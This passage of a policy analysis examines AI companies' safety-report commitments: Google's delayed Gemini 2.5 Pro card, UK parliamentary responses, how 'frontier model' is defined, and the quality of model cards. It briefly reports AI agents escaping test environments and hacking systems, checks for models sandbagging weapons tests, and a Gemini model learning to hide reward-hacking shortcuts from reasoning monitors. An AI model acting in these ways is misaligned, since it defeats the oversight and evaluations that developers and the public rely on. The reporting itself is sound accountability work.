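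Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from people who want AI companies to be more open. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had welcomed OpenAI's late GPT-4o card in 2024, objected in an online discussion that Google had not necessarily broken any commitment. It had promised to report its models' capabilities publicly, he pointed out, but not to do so by the time of release, and the White House commitments had the same gap. He accepted that Google might have broken the promise to assess risks before deployment, depending on how one read it and on facts he could not recall. He also thought that other companies were doing much worse. Google was at worst third-best at publishing the results of its evaluations, in his view, and Meta and xAI were far behind. (He had a further objection, that public release is the wrong moment to demand disclosure in the first place.)

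Others in the discussion replied that people naturally understand a promise to inform the public as a promise to do it in time to be useful. They argued that a company that knows this should not benefit later from a narrower reading. Google could easily have promised to publish within two months of release, they said, and then nobody would have been misled.

This is a good argument about good faith, and it explains why the delay annoyed people who had never read the Seoul text, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of that text. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, so the drafters could have set a deadline for model reports too, but they didn't. Most likely, the companies would not have accepted one or nobody insisted on it. In either case, the critics were asking Google to honour a term that was not in the agreement.

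A supporter of the letter also directed Stein-Perlman to Google's admission about UK AISI and to PauseAI's briefing, which makes separate charges under paragraphs I and VIII. Neither the charges nor the admission depends on a deadline for reports. Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the campaign without having read everything, and agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. He added that he might not care very much about those particular commitments.

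His concession was narrower than the charge in the letter, but it rested on the campaign's better arguments. One of the letter's defenders then said the late report bothered him mainly because it suggested that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release or used any outside testers. PauseAI UK might have persuaded more sceptics if it had begun with that concern. Instead, the signatories opened their account of the breach by observing that "no safety evaluation report accompanied" the model on 25 March, which is the complaint the Seoul text supports least.

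One participant in the discussion preferred a deadline of a month after release, because a same-day deadline might lead companies to rush their evaluations and make safety staff neglect more important work. Publishing a one-month timeline would have met the letter's second demand, which did not require reports on the day of release. It would also have given critics a deadline to hold companies to, so a company that values its freedom to launch quickly might prefer not to publish a timeline.

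### Google's reply and the choice of target

Google denied the accusation. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson also said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google gave Nolan a similar statement, in which it also stood by its testing and reporting processes.

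The reply was accurate, because UK AISI did receive the model, but a reader who saw only that statement would probably assume that the institute had received it before the public did. The statement also did not address the three demands. Google did not define deployment, give a timeline, or promise to name the testers of future models.

Stein-Perlman was right that Google was not the worst offender. When the letter appeared, seven weeks after Grok 4's launch, xAI had still not published a safety report for the model. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had concentrated on Google because it was close by. British politicians can question ministers about DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and has reason to care about the answers, but they have very little hold over xAI.

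The letter's defenders also argued that Meta and xAI already had poor reputations for safety, so another complaint about them would have told people little. Google DeepMind had a fairly good reputation, they said, and few people knew about its conduct over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The signatories made a related point, that Google had helped establish the standards it was now abandoning. The argument has some merit, because a promise is worth more from a company that people expect to keep it. But a campaign aimed at the company most likely to respond can mislead the public about which companies disclose least.

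### What ministers did about it

Parliamentarians had begun asking the government about Google before the letter appeared. One question, tabled on 24 June 2025, was whether the science secretary would hold discussions with Google on its compliance with the Seoul commitments. In a reply republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Google* (2025), junior minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in continuing discussions with developers about their safety frameworks. Parliamentarians also asked for the government's assessment of whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark's reply of 7 July, also on Parallel Parliament, repeated her first answer word for word, including its welcome for Google's new framework.

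Clark gave no assessment in either answer, although her department was well placed to make one because it includes UK AISI. The government must therefore have known that the institute had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before the launch. A minister could have told Parliament this in July, but the public first learned it at the end of August, when Google told a magazine.

Viscount Colville, who later signed the letter, raised the case in the House of Lords on 21 July. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that companies at the Bletchley summit had agreed not to release frontier models without a safety card, and asked whether Google's conduct strengthened the case for a legal duty to test. The relevant summit was Seoul, and no company made a promise that strict at either summit. Lord Vallance, the science minister, did not correct him or mention Google, but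 praised UK AISI's work. In the same debate, he promised a consultation on an AI bill and warned that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this".

The governing party had sounded more certain before it took office. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He was science secretary when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and when PauseAI UK published the letter. According to TIME, the press had already reported in February 2025 that the government was delaying its AI regulation plans to align itself more closely with the Trump administration. Miller argued that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that regulation should replace them.

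The government continued to get access to new models. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the Lords that UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, including some from Google DeepMind (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In a written question in January 2026, a parliamentarian referred to Google DeepMind having given the institute access to Gemini 3 before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. If the parliamentarian was right about Gemini 3, Google took a step it had not taken with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

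In his answer to that question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The letter's third demand had been for Google to name the government agencies that test each of its models, and the British government was now treating the same information as sensitive. Google could cite this in its defence, although paragraph VIII places the duty to explain on the company, and Google has named UK AISI without obvious harm.

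Ministers also did not keep consistently to this position. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### From promises to a possible law

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for binding rules. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposed a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, transparency requirements throughout an AI system's life, and prior approval for some high-risk systems. The committee observed that regulators could neither test systems before release nor block them, and that UK AISI still had no statutory power. These gaps had let Google decide when the institute would see Gemini 2.5 Pro.

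Two of the letter's signatories, Baroness Chakrabarti and Sir Desmond Swayne, sat on the committee, but this does not show that the letter led to the recommendation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), dates the start of the inquiry to July 2025, a month before the letter. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and it took evidence on matters such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners.

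Much of the pressure on ministers in 2026 came from newer events. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which has sections on the lack of statutory powers to access models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and safety evidence before release. The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro involved all three issues, but the committee referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

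The government resisted a bill for most of the autumn. Narayan, by now minister for AI, wrote to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). Five days later, another minister stated the official position in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The human rights committee had criticised this arrangement two weeks earlier because it leaves responsibility with a system's users instead of its designers. Users cannot, for example, write a model's safety report.

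Narayan was blunter at the Labour Party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that this was partly because he believed copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer she consulted thought he was overstating the law. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training models in Britain would not make companies publish safety reports on models they train abroad and offer to British users.

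On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles, including that developers should be open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing those risks. In a transcript published the same day, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". That would go well beyond what the parliamentarians had asked of Google, since evaluators inside a company would not have to wait for it to send them a model.

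Burnham did not specify when a company should publish its results or what would happen if it failed to. He had spoken to Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, two days earlier. He asked companies to be transparent but announced no law requiring it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted common international principles to come before further national legislation, and that the government had no timetable for an AI bill. He hoped for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, more than two and a half years after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

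On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several AI companies had also agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting convened by King Charles III. Google was one of the signatories.

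## Which models count as frontier models: GPT-4.1

The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. Google could hardly argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside them, since it had launched the model as its most advanced. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, explaining that the model "is not a frontier model". If OpenAI was right, it owed no report under the Seoul text. But companies and governments had never agreed on a test for what counts as a frontier model, and the tests they do use give different results.

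### The launch and the reactions

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with two smaller versions, mini and nano, and at first offered all three only to developers, through its API. OpenAI's post *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* said the new models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board" and described GPT-4.1 as "a leading model for coding". It also recommended the models for building agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The post has customer testimonials and a long appendix of test scores, but no section on safety.

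The next day, Manton Reece, a software developer and OpenAI customer, wrote that he didn't want to overreact but found the missing report "a little concerning", because he valued the transparency of system cards even when they were imperfect (Reece, 2025). Sizzltek's *GPT 4.1*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the model, quotes a harsher critic who "hate[s] the precedent this sets". The worry is fair, because if a company can avoid writing a report by calling a model ordinary, it has a reason to call more of its models ordinary.

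Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had run safety tests on GPT-4.1. In May OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, although it had said at the launch that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* attributes the change to user demand. About a month after the launch, OpenAI also posted results from some of its standard safety tests on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub.

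People use four tests to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 and for GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI had released as a research preview in February.

| A model is at the frontier if it ... | Source of the test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Seoul commitments | Probably not overall, though it led on some tasks | Probably not overall, though it led on some tasks |
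| is more powerful than the company's own best model | White House commitments, September 2023 wording | Yes if the comparison is GPT-4o, no if it is o1 | Yes if the comparison is GPT-4o, no if it is o1 |
| took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | SB 53 | Undisclosed, probably not | Undisclosed, more likely |
| adds a risk that earlier models did not pose | A common argument for exempting lesser models | Disputed | Readers can judge from its system card |

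### Comparing capabilities

OpenAI's appendix has the scores needed for the first two tests, at least among the company's own models. Of the five models, only o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
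| Paid freelance programming (SWE-Lancer) | 35.1% | 32.6% | 37.3% | 32.1% | 18.0% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.1 came first on one of these four benchmarks but was well behind the reasoning models in science and mathematics. OpenAI left rivals out of its comparison. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly scored 70% on SWE-bench, about 15 points more than GPT-4.1. Part of that gap may come from how each company ran the test, since OpenAI warned that prompts and tools greatly affect the score. Even so, GPT-4.1 was probably not the best model on the market for coding, its strongest area.

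This probably supports OpenAI under the Seoul definition, but the companies did not specify whether a frontier model has to match the most advanced models at everything, at most things or at one thing. GPT-4.1 set a record on a test of understanding long videos and could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. But if leading on one benchmark were enough, almost every new model from a large company would count as a frontier model. It is more sensible to compare models overall, and by that standard GPT-4.1 was close to the frontier but behind it.

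Even if everyone agreed on how to measure capability, a relative definition would have another drawback, because the frontier moves whenever a company releases a better model. OpenAI moved it the same week by releasing two more reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. A moving frontier is useful for keeping old and ordinary models out of scope, but a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack doesn't become safer because a competitor's model could help more. As the best models improve, the models just behind them can become dangerous without ever being frontier models under the Seoul text.

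The White House wording of September 2023 avoids that problem by comparing a model with the company's own best one. For GPT-4.1, the answer depends on which model was OpenAI's best. OpenAI chose to advertise the comparison with GPT-4o, saying GPT-4.1 was better "across the board". That was slightly exaggerated, because GPT-4.1 did better on nearly everything but was a point behind on one test of using software tools. Compared with o1, GPT-4.1 was better at fixing software and worse at science, mathematics and following complicated instructions. The commitment covers models that are more powerful "overall", and it would be a stretch to say that GPT-4.1 was more powerful overall than o1.

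OpenAI had a respectable case, under both promises it had signed, for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It made that case harder to believe by telling customers that GPT-4.1 was a leading model while telling people who asked about safety that it was not a frontier model. Both statements can be true, since a model can lead in coding without leading overall. But someone who read only the launch post would not have guessed that OpenAI thought the model wasn't advanced enough to need a safety report.

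### GPT-4.5 and the deleted sentence

OpenAI had already used the phrase "not a frontier model" that year, in the paper it published with GPT-4.5 on 27 February. It deleted the line within hours. The model could not have changed in that time, which suggests that OpenAI was not applying a fixed test when it wrote or removed the line.

GPT-4.5 is harder to classify than GPT-4.1. OpenAI called it "compute-intensive", and *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* describes it as the largest and most expensive model in OpenAI's range. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model, beat it at science, mathematics and fixing software.

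OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 on the day of its release in February, whether or not it considered the model frontier. In April, the only reason it gave for not publishing one for GPT-4.1 was that the model was not frontier. The two decisions are especially hard to reconcile because GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.5, so developers who switched as OpenAI advised moved from a model with a safety report to one without. OpenAI said in the launch post that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at a much lower cost.

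OpenAI could answer that a much larger model deserves a report even if its scores are unremarkable, because it may behave in unexpected ways, while a cheaper refinement of familiar technology does not. That policy would be coherent, but it would replace the capability test with a test of size, roughly as California later did.

### Counting operations

Under SB 53, a frontier model is one that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law was not in force when OpenAI released GPT-4.1. Developers must now publish a report at or before the deployment of any new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

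The California Department of Technology, which must review the definition every year, says the total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does. The company therefore can't avoid the law by counting only the last stage.

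A compute threshold has advantages over a comparison of capabilities. A developer planning a training run can know before it starts whether the law will apply, without arguing about which benchmarks matter. The law directs the department to favour definitions that allow early and simple decisions, and compute does well on both criteria. It does badly on a third, that people outside the company should be able to verify the answer. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.1 or how it trained the model. The low price suggests that the model is cheap to run, but a company can train a small model for a long time, so the price doesn't show how much compute went into training.

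The more serious weakness is that training compute is no longer a reliable guide to capability. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025). The model was one of the best at coding at the time and reportedly beat GPT-4.1 by 15 points at fixing software, but it was not a frontier model under California's definition.

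Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, provided far more evidence on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so even well-informed outsiders had wrongly placed models above that threshold.

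Anthropic appears to have counted in the same way as SB 53. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage, including reinforcement learning. If so, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not frontier models under the law, and Anthropic could have released them without the report required for such models.

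In a reply to the post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" allows for exceptions among the largest models, and guessed that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold. It also kept publishing system cards, so the gap in the definition has had no visible effect on its users. The gap matters more for a company that would rather not publish them. Such a company could now release a model as capable as some of the year's best and correctly say that it is not a frontier model under California law.

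Companies can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The definition refers to the compute used to train and modify a model, and does not mention the compute used to train the larger model that taught it. A regulator might count that compute too, but a developer could reasonably read the definition as excluding it.

The obvious fix is a lower threshold, and one of 10²⁵ operations came up in the US debate over federal legislation in late 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that rules meant for the most advanced systems would reach developers of less capable ones, and that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small rivals. The article puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times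 the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakens that comparison, because a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is at less than ten times the threshold. Sacks's point about small firms still holds, although lawmakers could address much of it with a revenue test like the one SB 53 already uses for its heavier duties.

A lower number would also need lowering again as training became more efficient, and each cut would bring in more models that nobody considers dangerous. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends its limited reach but accepts that the law's value depends on the state keeping its definition of "frontier" up to date. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

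A threshold could also be based on a measurement of the model itself instead of the computation used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits on progress using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss is more closely related to a model's ability than the number of operations used in training. But Kaplan, responding to the proposal, points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A threshold based on loss would therefore miss much of what made recent models more capable, and outsiders would again have to rely on the company to report the figure.

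California may come to rely less on the distinction between frontier and other models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Such standards would make a model's frontier status less important, though lawmakers would still have to decide how much to require of each developer.

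### Whether a lesser model needs a report

The remaining test is whether a model adds new risk, and it provides the best argument for OpenAI's decision. A company that has assessed a stronger model and found the risk acceptable can reasonably expect the same of a weaker one. Safety staff have limited time, and in the week of the GPT-4.1 launch OpenAI also released o3 and o4-mini, which were better at reasoning and more likely to be dangerous. A long report on GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI recommended for tasks such as classification and autocompletion, would have been a poor use of that time.

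This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. GPT-4.1 scored about ten points lower than o1 and o3-mini on difficult science questions, so it is unlikely to give much more help with biological weapons than they would. But it was better than both at fixing software, which is closer to the skills a cyberattack requires. None of these benchmarks measures dangerous capabilities directly.

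A weaker model can also be more likely to assist with harm. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. Sizzltek mentions separate evidence from a team led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more inclined to act against what its developers intend. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding problems, and a threefold increase may still be small if the starting rate was low. But comparing capabilities alone would miss this risk, since someone looking for help with a crime may get more from a fairly capable model that complies than from a more capable one that refuses.

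OpenAI's own test results may have contained good answers to these findings. But when a model is exempted from a safety report because it adds no new risk, outsiders can't check that claim without the test results, which would make up much of the report. OpenAI had given developers dozens of figures on how well GPT-4.1 wrote code, so publishing a few on how often it refused dangerous requests would not have been a great burden.

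A page or two would have been enough for OpenAI to name the stronger model whose assessment it was relying on, list the tests it had repeated with their results, and explain why it had not repeated the others. Google did much the same the following month in its revised card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A note like this would save most of the staff time that an exemption saves, and it would matter far less whether anyone called the model "frontier".

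## When a report is too thin

Google eventually published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta published one for Llama 4, but critics complained that neither contained enough. Page counts are a poor way to judge that complaint. A two-page note on a minor model may tell readers all they need, while a long document may consist mostly of benchmark scores. It is better to ask what a reader can learn from a report. None of the pledges defines an adequate one, but their purpose suggests five questions that a reader should be able to answer:

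- Which dangers did the developer test for?
- How did it test for them?
- Who ran the tests?
- What were the results?
- Why did the developer decide that it could release the model?

The fifth answer depends on the other four. If a company says only that its model is safe, outsiders have nothing to check. If the company publishes scores without explaining what score would have worried it, outsiders can't tell good results from bad ones.

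### The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology made the best-known complaint about the card of 16 April 2025. He called it "meager documentation for Google's top AI model" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Kahn and Nolan report that the card's lateness and lack of detail also worried him. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

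Google used a full page of the card to compare the model's performance with that of five competitors on a dozen benchmarks. On safety, it listed the kinds of test it had run, including evaluations under its safety framework, but gave no results from those evaluations and did not name the dangers they covered. Readers could follow a link to the framework and infer that these dangers probably included biological weapons and cyberattacks.

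The only safety figures in the card come from five automated tests of ordinary behaviour, such as whether the model broke Google's content rules. Google reported each result as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. Text violations, for example, fell by 3.6 percentage points. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether the rate fell from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

The figures also depended heavily on how Google ran the tests. In the May revision, Google recalculated the results for the same March model using "new and improved evaluations". The reported gain in text safety rose from 3.6 points to 7.0, while the gain in safety with images fell from 4.2 points to 0.8, and the gain in following instructions safely fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google warned readers not to compare the two sets, and the later one may well be more accurate. But anyone who relied on the April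 figures was using numbers that could change several-fold with the method, and Google had described each method in about a line.

Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many harmless requests and sounded "preachy". It said an internal council had reviewed the test data and decided to release the model, but did not give the council's reasons. The card did not mention outside testers, and Nolan quotes the UK parliamentarians' later complaint that this "minimal 'model card'" lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations".

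Bankston's criticism was fair when he made it, but Google was open about the card being incomplete. Google wrote in the card's opening paragraph that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", and it added those results within weeks.

### The Llama 4 card

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. In the model card, Meta (2025) named three "critical risks": weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety, and cyberattacks.

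Meta wrote that it had "applied expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to find out whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it did not report the results. On child safety, it described a team of experts and a larger set of tests, but again gave no results.

The passage on cyberattacks is better. Meta identified the abilities a model would need to automate or speed up an attack, built challenges to test for them, and tried these on Llama 4 and "peer models". It concluded that its models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This at least gives readers a conclusion, but Meta published no scores, did not name the other models, and did not explain what it would have counted as catastrophic.

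The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, reached much the same view of the weapons passage in its 2025 comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It found that the passage gave no classification under a safety framework, no details of method and no information about scope.

Meta gave precise details on some other subjects. It reported that training had taken 7.38 million hours of chip time and caused an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. It also published a suggested system prompt, which includes an instruction never to lecture people and is more than twice as long as the passage on chemical and biological weapons.

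Meta has one defence that Google lacks, which is that it released Llama 4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Outsiders could therefore download the model and test it themselves. This makes a thin report less harmful for researchers who have the money and skill to fill the gaps.

However, open weights also make testing before release more important. Google can add a filter to Gemini or withdraw it, but Meta can't recall copies of Llama 4 that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain those copies or remove their safeguards. In its tests of common uses, Meta evaluated Llama together with Llama Guard 3, a separate program that filters requests and answers, but a malicious user could leave that program out. Meta told developers to do safety testing for their own applications, which is sensible advice for a company building a customer-service chatbot, but few such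 companies could test whether a model helps with nerve agents.

### Fuller reports from the same months

Google's own May revision is a useful comparison, because it covers the same model as the April card and is only ten pages longer.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, April card | Llama 4 card | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers? | Not named, except through a link to the safety framework | Weapons, child safety, cyberattacks | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deceptive behaviour |
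| How tested? | A list of test types | General descriptions | Named benchmarks and described tasks |
| By whom? | Google's own teams; no mention of outsiders | Meta's red team and unnamed experts | Google's own teams, plus unnamed outsiders whose weapons results Google left out |
| With what result? | Nothing on dangerous capabilities | No scores; one conclusion, on cyberattacks | Scores or written findings in all four areas |
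| Why release it? | An internal council decided | No catastrophic cyber risk; no reason given on weapons | The model was below every danger level |

The pages on cyberattacks show how much the additions helped. Google defined one danger level as a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. It reported that the March model had solved 75 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. The hard challenges were set at the level of an experienced professional, and Google argued that only these resembled real attacks. A critic could reply that a skilled attacker would save a lot of time by giving the model the medium tasks, and Google partly accepted this by using a second set of tests for such help. The April card did not include enough detail for anyone outside Google to raise this objection.

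The May card still had gaps. Google said its experts had not asked the model open-ended questions about chemical weapons, but that outside testers had covered chemistry. It then wrote that it would "report solely on internal evaluations", so readers did not learn who the outside testers were or what they had found. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted by MIT, records a similar gap for the Gemini app, where Google mentioned outside reviewers without naming them.

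Google also reported two results on automated AI research that seem inconsistent, and did not explain how they fit together. In the summary table, it gave the model an average score of 0.73 on a scale set by a good human-written solution. In the text, it wrote that the model achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on the same benchmark. Google had recalculated the first figure using METR's method. The discrepancy matters because Google relied on the model's poor performance against experts to conclude that the model was probably below the danger level.

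Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 went further, with 16 pages on biological and chemical risks and results from more than ten evaluations. One was a trial of how much the model helped people with the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Another tested whether the model could get dangerous DNA past the checks companies run before synthesising it. Anthropic also named Deloitte as an outside firm that had done expert red-teaming. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies had disclosed about these risks. It rated Anthropic's level of detail high and Google's moderate, and found no disclosures for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

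Anthropic compared the results with human performance as well as with other models. A score of 60% on a virology test means little to most readers, but they can understand a comparison with trained virologists.

### Attempts to score disclosure

Researchers have tried to quantify such judgements. In a study published in August 2025, Wang and colleagues scored companies against the White House commitments. They took the wording of their yes-or-no indicators directly from the commitments and counted only what companies had published themselves. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, while OpenAI scored 83%.

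Companies score higher under this method by publishing evidence on more subjects. Yes-or-no scoring is more consistent, but it gives a good report the same score as a barely sufficient one, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be too simple. For example, sixteen pages on biological weapons could earn the same single point for reporting safety evaluations as a much shorter account.

A zero is also ambiguous. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, but some may have had excellent security and chosen not to describe it. Wang and colleagues point out that companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, so low scores on the other seven don't prove that a company broke them.

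The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, scores companies on more specific facts. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of the index's December 2025 edition, gave Meta zero on a question about the five largest public datasets used to build its model, because Meta had not named them. The Llama 4 card describes the training data as a mix of public and licensed material and information from Meta's products.

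The index therefore gives credit only for details, not general descriptions, which is a better standard for judging thin reports. If the same standard were applied to weapons tests, Meta would get no credit for writing that experts had designed some evaluations. But a list of datasets is more useful to someone studying copyright or bias than to someone worried about cyberattacks, so a company could raise its score without saying anything more about danger. The index also can't establish whether a company's disclosures are true.

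The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' conduct as well as their openness. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

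Expert reviewers can notice a weak argument that a checklist would count as a disclosure, but their grades depend more on their beliefs about AI than a checklist score does. Axios notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns, so a C+ partly reflects how much safety work the reviewers think the technology needs. The reviewers relied mostly on public material, supplemented by a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer, including all three that failed. Those three may have failed because they do little safety work or because they disclose little of what they do, and the grade alone doesn't show which.

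Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about filters, which customers often choose themselves. It is less convincing as a reason not to publish test results, since customers need to know what a model can do before choosing suitable controls.

### Whether reports have improved

By late 2026, Google's reports were far more detailed. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that Google's latest frontier model was available to everyone. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's safety work the same day.

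Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, compared with seven in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of the first three, separate sections describe possible misuse, Google's risk assessment, independent external testing and Google's conclusions. Google also considered whether the model recognised the weapons tests and deliberately did badly on them, which would make a reassuring score meaningless. It concluded that AI was beginning to automate parts of AI research but was not significantly speeding up the whole process.

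Dragan and Popa also disclosed a mistake that was much harder to admit than the limitations in the April 2025 card, which were too many refusals and a preachy tone. During one training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to hide some of its behaviour, and Google used the episode to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

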